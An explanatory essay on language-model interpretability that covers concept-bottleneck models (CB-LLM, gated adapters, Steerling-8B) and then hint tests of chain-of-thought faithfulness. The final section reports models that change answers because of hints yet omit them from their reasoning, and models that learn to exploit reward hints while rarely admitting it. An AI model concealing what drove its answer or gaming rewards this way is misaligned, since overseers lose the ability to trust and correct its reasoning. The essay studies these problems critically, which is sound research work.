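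The second survey measures plausibility. Workers saw no weights or scores, and the survey let them justify their choice only by relevance to the text or to the prediction. ChatGPT could write five sensible reasons for any review without access to the classifier, and workers would probably prefer them to "Engaging podcasts". Yet that entry correctly identifies the score that contributed most to the answer, and only the score's name is wrong. A worker who rejects the entry cannot tell whether the name or the contribution is wrong.

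As in the bird model, the weighted sum gives each concept's exact contribution. The classifier has no side channel, so its output depends on the concept scores, and the full set of scores accounts for it completely. These properties follow from the classifier's structure, so no survey is needed to establish them. An explanation that lists five of as many as 476 concepts can still omit a lot, and Sun and colleagues do not report how much of the total the five account for. They nonetheless cite the two surveys as evidence that CB-LLM's explanations are faithful in the slides for their ICLR 2025 presentation.

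### Why four concepts cannot choose the next word

For text generation, Sun and colleagues used the categories of each dataset as the concepts, so the AG News model has only four: world, sports, business and technology. An unfinished report about the Detroit Lions beating the Chicago Bears and another about Lindsay Davenport winning a tennis match both score high on sports and low on the other three. If the final layer received only those four scores, and they were the same for both reports, it would have to predict the same next word for both, even though the first might need "Bears" and the second the name of Davenport's opponent.

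They therefore placed a second layer, made of unnamed units, beside the concept layer. The final layer computes a total for each word v in the vocabulary from both:

t_v = Σ_j W_vj c_j + Σ_m U_vm s_m

Here c_j are the concept scores, s_m are the values of the unnamed units, and W and U are weights. Hybrid image models have the same structure.

As in those models, the final layer can learn to ignore the concept scores, because the unnamed units can also encode the topic. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single unnamed unit encodes the answer and a linear layer reads it off. Anyone can see from the weights exactly how the model reached its answer, but the named concepts played no part.

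### Removing concept information from the side channel

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a model learn opposing tasks. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed units. Meanwhile, the unnamed layer learns to minimise

L_e = Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four concepts, L_e is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each concept a probability of 25%. Training therefore pushes the unnamed layer toward values from which this classifier can't tell the topic. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier once training is complete.

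A linear classifier can miss information that the model can still use. In the invented example below, two unnamed units each take the value 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The totals are 3(s₁ + s₂) for "goal", −3(s₁ + s₂) for "match", 3(s₁ − s₂) for "profit" and −3(s₁ − s₂) for "shares".

| s₁ | s₂ | Word with the highest total | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | goal | Sports |
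| −1 | −1 | match | Sports |
| 1 | −1 | profit | Business |
| −1 | 1 | shares | Business |

Both units average zero for sports and zero for business, so a linear classifier can do no better than give each topic 50%. The adversarial loss is then as low as it can go, yet the unnamed units alone always give a word on the right topic a probability above 99%. Training may never produce such an arrangement, since the concept scores already supply the topic. Training a new, nonlinear classifier on the unnamed units of the finished model could test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report doing so.

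### Detection and steering

They tested the text-generating models, built on Llama 3 8B, on detection and steering. For detection, they checked whether the concept with the highest score matched the text's category. For steering, they set one concept score to 100 and the others to 0, had the model write without a prompt for 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and used a separate classifier to check whether the result belonged to the chosen category. The chance figures below are one divided by the number of categories.

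| Dataset | Detection, ordinary Llama 3 | Detection, CB-LLM | Steering, chance | Steering, no adversarial training | Steering, CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.9% | 96.4% | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp | 98.5% | 98.6% | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 94.9% | 94.4% | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 99.2% | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Detection was just as good without adversarial training, so the large difference in steering must come from how the model used the scores. This is good evidence that the unnamed units had been carrying the topic and that adversarial training reduced it. (Sun and colleagues call steering without it close to random, but on AG News it succeeded twice as often as chance and on DBpedia three times as often.)

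The steered text was somewhat less fluent in places. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. They describe the results as similar to the ordinary model's, but on Yelp perplexity was 13.0 for CB-LLM and 6.6 for the ordinary model. They note that text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

Steering shows that a concept score can control the topic when someone sets it to an extreme value and there is no earlier text to influence the model. It doesn't show how much the score matters at its usual value in the middle of an article. To measure that, one could replace the concept scores with their averages and count how often the predicted next word changes.

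Debot and Marra propose the opposite test, the Sidechannel Independence Score, which is the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel's values no longer depend on the input. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. They also argue that making a model use its concepts is a weaker requirement than making it rely less on the side channel. Adversarial training addresses the weaker requirement, because it removes only the four topics from the unnamed units. An explanation based on the sports score could correctly explain why a sentence is about sport without explaining why it contains the word "Bears".

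Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with four named units. Two units detect harmless and harmful requests, and a user can set the other two to make the reply harmless or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and steering worked 91.4% of the time. The units are useful controls, but they don't explain the content of a reply.

### Concept units at several layers

CB-LLM reads its concepts from the language model's final output. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attached small modules to several layers instead. With RoBERTa, each of the 12 layers has 56 concept units. A learned gate can suppress any unit for a given word, and the module then combines the values for all the words into one value per unit. The total for label k is

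o_k = Σ_ℓ Σ_j a_kℓ c_ℓj w_kj + b_k

where c_ℓj is the value of unit j at layer ℓ, w_kj is its weight, and a_kℓ is the weight that label k gives to the layer. All the information reaches this sum through the concept units, so there is no side channel. But a_kℓ itself depends on the values of the units. The sum therefore gives the exact contributions for one text, but, unlike the sum in CB-LLM's classifier, it can't be used directly to calculate the effect of changing a unit.

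The units have no names during training. Extra loss terms encourage the model to use few units at a time and to avoid duplicates. After training, two language models each propose a name for every unit, based on the phrases and examples that activate it, and a third chooses between the two names. Ranjbar and colleagues argue that a plausible name does not show that the model uses the concept, so they test separately whether the names fit the units and whether the model uses the concepts.

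To test whether the model uses the units, they zeroed the ones that contributed most and measured how much the probability of the relevant output dropped. They then repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Task and measure | Ordinary model | With concept units | Drop, top units removed | Drop, random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
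| AG News, accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Toxic comments, F1 | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Missing verb, accuracy | 0.527 | 0.508 | 0.316 | 0.004 |

Macro-F1 is the average over the labels of F1, which combines precision and recall. Performance dropped most for emotions, especially rare ones. Most of the loss disappeared (macro-F1 0.509) when the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the task first, froze it and trained only the concept units and final layers. As with CW-Net, that version's explanations apply to the rebuilt model, not the original.

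The large differences in the last two columns are easy to obtain because the researchers chose the top units with the formula that computes the output. Removing those units was almost bound to lower the output, while most random units contribute very little. On the emotion task, a version trained without the extra loss terms had an even larger drop, 0.371, although its units were more redundant. Ranjbar and colleagues accept that the test shows reliance on the units but doesn't show that the units have clear meanings.

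To test the names, they had a language model check 100 units per task against the phrases and examples that activated them, in three separate passes. By majority vote, 65% of the names met the strict standard. One unit named "Politics" responded mainly to sports and injuries, with phrases such as "knee" and "Champions League". The average score for how well the evidence supported a name was 4.02 out of 5, close to the 4.12 in CB-LLM's first survey. The judges and questions differed, but an average of about 4 can evidently occur even when a third of the names fail the strict standard. The test was also lenient in one respect, since it used the same kind of evidence that had suggested the names, not new texts.

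Ranjbar and colleagues also retrained CB-LLM on AG News and measured how closely each concept was associated with a single category. CB-LLM scored 0.82 and their own model 0.51. CB-LLM's higher score is consistent with the correction in step 3 tying concepts to categories, though concepts written for one category at a time would score fairly high even without it.

Controlling a model does not require accurate concept names either. Ranjbar and colleagues froze the toxicity model and trained only a small set of multipliers on its concept values, without using the names. Changing only the identity mentioned in a comment then shifted the toxicity total by 0.236 on average, down from 0.448, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698. Successful steering in CB-LLM is likewise weak evidence that a concept's name is right.

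The missing-verb task comes closest to text generation. A Qwen model with 768 concept units and no side channel filled in one verb from its full vocabulary. It was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary model, but an average of 546 units were active at once, far too many for a person to read as an explanation of one word.

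## Steerling-8B, a language model trained from the start with a concept layer

CB-LLM and the gated adapters both start from a trained language model, whose internal values took shape before the concepts were introduced. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B with a concept layer from the first step. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model's release in February, calls it the first language model of this size that can explain every token it produces. A technical report published in June, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the architecture and most of the tests. All the measurements of Steerling-8B below are the company's own, but it has published the base model's weights, so outsiders can repeat many of them.

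Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order, before moving to the next block, whereas most language models generate one token after another. For each masked position, the model's 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers.

### One hidden state in three parts

An ordinary model's final layer computes a total for each token directly from h. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

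h = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i and û = Σ_j u_j U_j

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training. Each has a score k_i between 0 and 1 and a direction K_i, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The second part, û, has the same form but comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever is left of h. The final layer is linear, so the total for a token y is also a sum of three parts:

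t_y = Σ_i k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ_j u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

W_y holds the final layer's weights for that token. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at a time.

In the invented example below, the model fills the gap in "She put her savings in a ___". The weight is the product of a concept's direction and the token's weights.

| Part | Score | Weight, "bank" | Contribution, "bank" | Weight, "boat" | Contribution, "boat" |
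|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance (known) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.60 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Boating (known) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Singular nouns (discovered) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.60 | – | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 6.00 | | 3.00 |

A lead of 3.00 makes "bank" about 20 times as likely as "boat". The remainder supplies 10% of the total for "bank". Setting only "personal finance" to 0 lowers "bank" to 2.40 and "boat" to 2.55, which makes "boat" slightly more likely than "bank".

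### The losses that shape the split

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language-modeling loss rewards correct predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known scores with labels for each passage. A label applies to the whole passage, so the model combines its token scores into one probability, 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t), that the concept appears somewhere.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to match what is left of h after subtracting the directions of the labeled concepts.
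- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that they don't encode the same information.

The concept loss does not constrain where in a passage a concept scores highly. For a passage about finance, a finance score of 0.99 on a single comma would satisfy it. The independence loss detects only linear relationships, a gap similar to the one in CB-LLM's adversarial training.

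Guide Labs also randomly drops the remainder during training, so that the final layer can't rely on it too much, and often replaces the model's own scores for known concepts with the labels. In small test runs, phasing out this replacement early made the known concepts' directions fit their names much less well (about 2.6 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.7). The model's capabilities stayed the same, so, as with the image classifiers, good predictions didn't depend on the concepts being accurately named.

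### Why the sum is always exact

Because the remainder is included, the three parts add up to h whatever the concept scores are. The final layer therefore receives exactly what it would without a concept layer, as Guide Labs notes in an appendix. The attribution is exact for the same reason. If random numbers replaced the direction for "personal finance", the table would still add up, because the remainder would change to make up the difference.

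As a result, the total would not change if the concept layer scored the same hidden state differently. Suppose it had given "personal finance" a score of 0.45 instead of 0.9. The concept's contribution to "bank" would fall by 1.80, the remainder would rise from 0.60 to 2.40, and the total would still be 6.00. A concept intervention changes the total only because the person making it holds the remainder fixed. In the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, any change in a score reaches the final predictor, whatever caused it.

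An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no remainder. Its final layer received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through concepts. In later test runs with a small model, Guide Labs found that this design predicted text clearly worse. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage, accuracy was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. The company included the remainder to avoid this loss, but gave up the structural guarantee that the output depends on the concepts.

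### How much the concepts carry

Whether the concepts matter therefore has to be measured. In February, Guide Labs reported that the known and discovered concepts together supplied over 84% of the contribution to each token on average, and its June figure is 87.6%. Guide Labs calculates this share by adding the absolute contributions of k̂ and û and dividing by the sum for all three parts. For "bank" in the example, this gives (3.80 + 1.60)/6.00, or 90%.

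The figure is weak evidence of how much the known concepts contribute. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to supply whatever the known concepts leave out, so a model whose known concepts contributed nothing could still score close to 100%. The figure also includes contributions that don't affect the choice between the two words, such as the 1.60 that "singular nouns" adds to both.

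A small remainder can also decide the answer. Suppose a third candidate, "bond", gets 5.70 from the concepts and 0.10 from the remainder. On the concepts alone, "bond" beats "bank" by 5.70 to 5.40. With the remainder added, "bank" wins by 6.00 to 5.80.

Better evidence comes from removing the remainder from the finished model. Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so for those tasks the two concept parts contain most of what the final layer needs. Removing the discovered part as well would show how well the model performs with only the concepts named in advance.

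### Names given before and after training

The known concepts come from Atlas, an automated labeling system. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 tagged 44 million passages with short phrases. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and Mistral Small named each cluster. A smaller network then labeled about 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts. Mistral Small rated the relevance of a sample of those labels on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. The average was 2.94.

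Guide Labs also had eight people rate the names. They saw words typical of the passages for a concept and judged how well several names fitted them, without knowing who or what had written each name. Across 34 concepts, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. The study supports the names as descriptions of labeled text, but it didn't involve Steerling-8B's scores.

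Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts with an area under the ROC curve of 96.2%, meaning that a passage labeled with a concept gets a higher score than an unlabeled one about 96% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold could be set to catch about 90% of the labeled passages while wrongly flagging about 10% of the others. For a concept that appears in 10 of 10,000 passages, that threshold would give 9 correct detections and about 1,000 false alarms. Most of the model's more than 33,000 concepts are rare, so the precision of the few concepts it reports for a given token would be more useful to a reader.

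Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each discovered concept after the output tokens whose likelihood the concept's direction raises most. Discovered concepts include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, typos and broken Unicode. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own numerical values, most scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts. A language model rated both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness.

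Such a name describes what a concept promotes but not what activates it. A concept that promotes "colour" and "centre" might respond to British place names, to British spellings earlier in the text, or to something unrelated that often appeared with them in the training data.

### Adding and suppressing concepts

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states at several layers. A language model then gives the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expresses the concept and one for quality. The table shows the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

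| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before further training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before further training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Finished model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, but even in the finished model its combined rating is no better than what a description in the prompt achieved earlier. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) separately tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality rating from 1.633 to 1.371.

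Before the further training, about a third of the tested concepts never activated in the concept layer, however strongly Guide Labs added their directions. This early failure is more informative about the explanations, because it means that the direction that influences the output for these concepts differed from the pattern that the layer detects as the concept. Guide Labs attributes the failure to the fact that concept directions had never been added during training. It then trained the model to give an added concept a high score and to favour words typical of it. This improves the control, but it doesn't show that concepts arise the same way when the model reads ordinary text.

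There is less evidence that suppressing concepts works. Nguyen gives ratings for adding concepts but none for suppressing them. In Nguyen's example of suppression, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, and the aim is to stop the model from using the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" by removing its contribution at the concept layer. The method in the June report first pushes the hidden states away from the concept at earlier layers, then lowers the totals of the tokens the concept promotes. Subtracting a concept's full contribution also raised the tokens that the concept normally discourages. For a concept about publishing, the subtraction promoted "problem" and "breakpoint".

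### Benchmarks and scale

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, including 150 billion in a final stage with more mathematics and code. The table compares it with open models of similar size. The first average covers all seven benchmarks Guide Labs used, and the average in the last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
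|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says its model outperforms those trained at comparable budgets. It does outperform LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model. The lead over the first two comes entirely from GSM8K, where Steerling-8B's score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the final stage of training. The models differ so much in data and compute that it is impossible to tell how much the concept layer lowers performance.

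Guide Labs made a better comparison using pairs of smaller models that were identical except for the concept layer. It found that the layer made predictions slightly worse and that the gap did not grow with scale. The compute targets differ by a factor of only 31 for the models with a concept layer and 17 for the ordinary models, although Guide Labs describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest target. Its loss of 2.72 was close to the 2.61 forecast from the small models, but without an otherwise identical model that lacks the layer, we can't tell how much the layer affects predictions at 8 billion parameters.

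The company's main result is that interpretability and capability improve together. As compute increased, the concept loss and the independence loss fell, the concepts' share of the contribution rose, and the directions for known concepts matched their names better. The first two measures are training losses, and the reconstruction loss raises the third, so most of the result is that larger models meet their training objectives better. Only the match between names and directions was not directly trained by any loss in these runs. Ismail and colleagues had found that detection, measured by the area under the ROC curve, stayed flat across model sizes. None of the four measures tests whether the concepts explain how a model reached its answer.

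### The layers below the concepts

The main objection to Steerling-8B's explanations is that the concepts appear only after all 32 layers. The attribution exactly describes the input to the last step, but the computation that produced the hidden state and its concept scores remains as opaque as in any other language model.

The right answers to two invented prompts, "One ticket costs £6, so two cost £___" and "One ticket costs £6, so three cost £___", are 12 and 18. A concept's contribution to the gap between the logits for those two tokens is its score times a fixed number. If "arithmetic" and "ticket prices" have the same scores for both prompts, they contribute the same amount to the gap each time and can't account for the different answers. The difference must come from discovered concepts, the remainder, or leakage through small variations in the known scores. A discovered concept for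 the number 12 would complete the table, but the explanation would then be that the model wrote "12" because its concept for 12 was active. This wouldn't explain the multiplication, which happened in layers before the concept layer.

Guide Labs makes a related criticism of probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's hidden state. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses the concept. Steerling-8B's known scores also come from a small network that learns to predict labels from the hidden state. Unlike a probe's predictions, these scores are supposed to contribute to the output, but they cancel out while the remainder is in place. Training the whole model together may still have organised the hidden state around the concepts. The small effect of removing the remainder is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that earlier layers use the concepts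 in reasoning.

The company's definition of an inherently interpretable model has five conditions:

- Nativeness: the items in the explanation are part of the computation.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
- Interpretation: each description accurately fits its item.
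- Coverage: the items account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Nativeness and agreement together come close to dependence, interpretation is name accuracy, and coverage is a partial form of completeness. Guide Labs calls this a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and doesn't claim to explain every neuron or attention head, so the objection is compatible with the definition. Agreement is exact when the intervention changes a concept score and keeps the remainder fixed, but it would be just as exact for a meaningless direction. The concept table can't be used to predict the effect of a change in layer 10.

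Ismail and colleagues offer a partial answer, a method for tracing a concept score back to the words in the prompt. It gradually changes each word's internal representation from that of a masked position to that of the real word, and adds up how sensitive the score is along the way. For the ticket prompts, this could show that "two" mattered, but not that the model multiplied. Guide Labs argues that the mask is a sound starting point because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. But training includes only masked positions and real words, not the representations in between.

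### Reasoning over many tokens

An attribution explains one prediction, given all the text already in place. Guide Labs adds up the contributions over a passage into a single list of concepts. For a reply to someone who asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the five concepts shown include "Risk and Danger" at 0.017, "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011 and "Second-Person Address" at 0.0064. Guide Labs doesn't state the units. If the numbers are shares of the total, the five concepts together account for about 5% of it.

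Such a list can show that a passage drew on investing and risk, but not whether a warning in the second sentence led to the advice in the fifth. When Steerling-8B writes the fifth sentence, its layers can use the earlier text and the internal values they computed for it, but not the earlier concept scores, which were used only to predict tokens at their own positions. Information can therefore pass from one sentence to another without going through the concept layer. Even if "Risk and Danger" contributed strongly to both sentences, the advice might already have been determined when the model processed the question. Finding out would require changing the warning and having the model write the rest again.

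## Whether written reasoning mentions the hint that changed the answer

The sentences in a chain of thought don't come with numerical contributions that can be added up to show how much of the answer they leave unexplained. Researchers can still use a hint test to check whether the reasoning is complete with respect to one influence at a time. They add a hint and, if it changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

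### Counting the answers that moved

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test in its usual form, on multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that favours one of the wrong options, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
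4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, the mention rate is the share in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Most papers call it the faithfulness rate, although it measures only one part of faithfulness. If a model answers 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 answers, and 80 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the mention rate is 80/200, or 40%.

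Some of the 200 answers would have changed even without the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and small changes in wording made models switch answers about 1–5% of the time, whereas their hints made reasoning models switch about 10–30% of the time. To correct for this, a researcher could ask all 1,000 questions again without a hint. If 30 answers switch to the option the hint would have favoured, chance probably accounts for about 30 of the original 200 switches and the hint for the other 170. The corrected rate of mentioning the hint would then be between 29% (50/170), if all 30 chance cases mentioned it, and 47% (80/170), if none did.

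The correction matters most for hints that have little effect. If only 50 answers had changed, 30 of them by chance, and 20 chains had mentioned the hint, the uncorrected rate would still be 40%. But the hint would have caused only 20 of the changes, and the chains might have mentioned it in all 20 cases.

### From reordered options to reasoning models

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts that contained solved examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct choice always had the same letter (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as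 36% across a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

When the biased prompt changed the model's answer, the chain of thought changed to support the new answer. In an example about a soccer player who shot "from outside the eighteen", the model wrote under the biased prompt that this was not a common phrase in soccer. Someone who read only that chain would attribute the answer to poor knowledge of soccer rather than to a pattern of answer letters.

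Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they used questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint:

- Sycophancy: someone's opinion about the answer.
- Consistency: an indication that the model has already given this answer.
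- Visual pattern: a layout that singles out one option.
- Metadata: the supposed answer inside formatting tags.
- Grader hacking: a clue to what the automatic grader expects.
- Unethical information: an answer that someone obtained without authorisation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions.

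Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the mention rate modestly at first, but the gains then levelled off. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints that earned reward without solving the task, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is not surprising, because rewarding only the final answer gives models no extra credit for saying where the answer came from.

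### Twelve open-weight models and two judges

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from the same two sources. The five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers in 29,880 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the mention rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues had reported. Young gives three probable reasons. Young's hints were more explicit, for instance describing the grader in plain English where Chen and colleagues had used Python code. The company serving the model may have updated it. The judge may also have accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Chua and Evans had measured 59% for the same model with their own hints. Because the mention rate depends on the hints and the judge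 as well as the model, we can learn little about the models by comparing rates between studies.

Young's second judge shows how much the choice of judge matters. It first searched each chain for keywords, such as a mention of a professor's opinion, and counted any match as an acknowledgment. It then sent chains without a match to a panel of three language models. Sonnet instead judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer.

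| Hint | Answers changed | Mention rate, Sonnet | Mention rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the chains in the sycophancy cases apparently referred to the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A chain can mention the opinion but argue for the same option on other grounds, which conceals the opinion's effect on the answer. The two judges' labels differ on whether such a chain acknowledges the hint.

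Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure (the consistency and sycophancy hints) and that rankings are stable across the two judges. The table doesn't support this for sycophancy, which ranks fourth of five with Sonnet as the judge and first with the other judge. Some models also change rank, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which is seventh with Sonnet (68.3%) and first with the other judge (98.9%).

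Chance may partly explain the low rate for consistency hints, because those hints changed only 11% of answers. If chance alone had moved 3% of answers to the hinted option, and none of those chains of thought mentioned the hint, Sonnet's rates of mentioning the hint would rise to 49% for consistency and 84% for unethical information, leaving most of the gap between them.

Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it mentioned the hint, and inferred that training matters more. DeepSeek's newer model mentioned the hint more often than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B. But the models differ in many ways, and the weak effect of size doesn't establish which of the other differences explains the variation in mention rates.

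How often the hint is mentioned also depends on which text the researcher reads. A reasoning model usually writes its chain of thought separately from its reply to the user. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, although a short reply leaves out most of the chain regardless of what the chain contains. Either way, someone who reads only the reply usually won't see the hint mentioned.

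### Results on newer models

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Their responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had very few trials. These figures are much lower than Young's, but they measure something different, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it and answered correctly. Omitting a hint that had no effect on the answer does not make the reasoning incomplete.

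Mehta also found that telling the models someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned hints (21.8%). Instructing them to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models more likely to follow the hints. Because an instruction can easily produce a high mention rate, the rate is hard to interpret unless the test includes questions without hints.

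Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and in the baseline trials they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had seen the hint and chosen not to report it. But the question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint when asked, even if it hadn't used the hint earlier.

A mention rate doesn't show how often models follow hints in the first place. Combining the two gives the share of all answers that follow a hint without acknowledging it:

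unmentioned following = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − mention rate)

Young's models followed 34% of the text hints and didn't acknowledge 30% of those, so by this measure they followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 10% of runs.

Some hints are hard to use without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models with hints that a model has to work out, for example by solving an arithmetic expression. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 0.30 for any model and type of hint. This held even for hints that the model could have decoded without a chain of thought, so the need to calculate can't fully explain the low rates. The paper conjectures that later training may have made writing out the reasoning a habit.

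### The case against chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless other evidence supports it. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It has to meet four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the conclusion.
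- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning, not on some other factor.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness is an awkward condition for faithfulness, because a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning would contain that bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is not strictly required, but they also say that the four conditions are jointly necessary.

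They propose that researchers and developers not treat a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without further verification. Where people will rely on a chain, they want its faithfulness tested rigorously and the results reported alongside any claim that it explains a model's behaviour. They would still use chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, asked whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggested that they might.

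Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought to find out how often researchers rely on chains as explanations. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain matching the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and for autonomous robots (14 of 37). An earlier version, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 such papers overall and put the share for autonomous systems at 63%, compared with 38% in the new version. The numbers evidently depend on what counts as relying on the chain, but both versions suggest that the practice is common.

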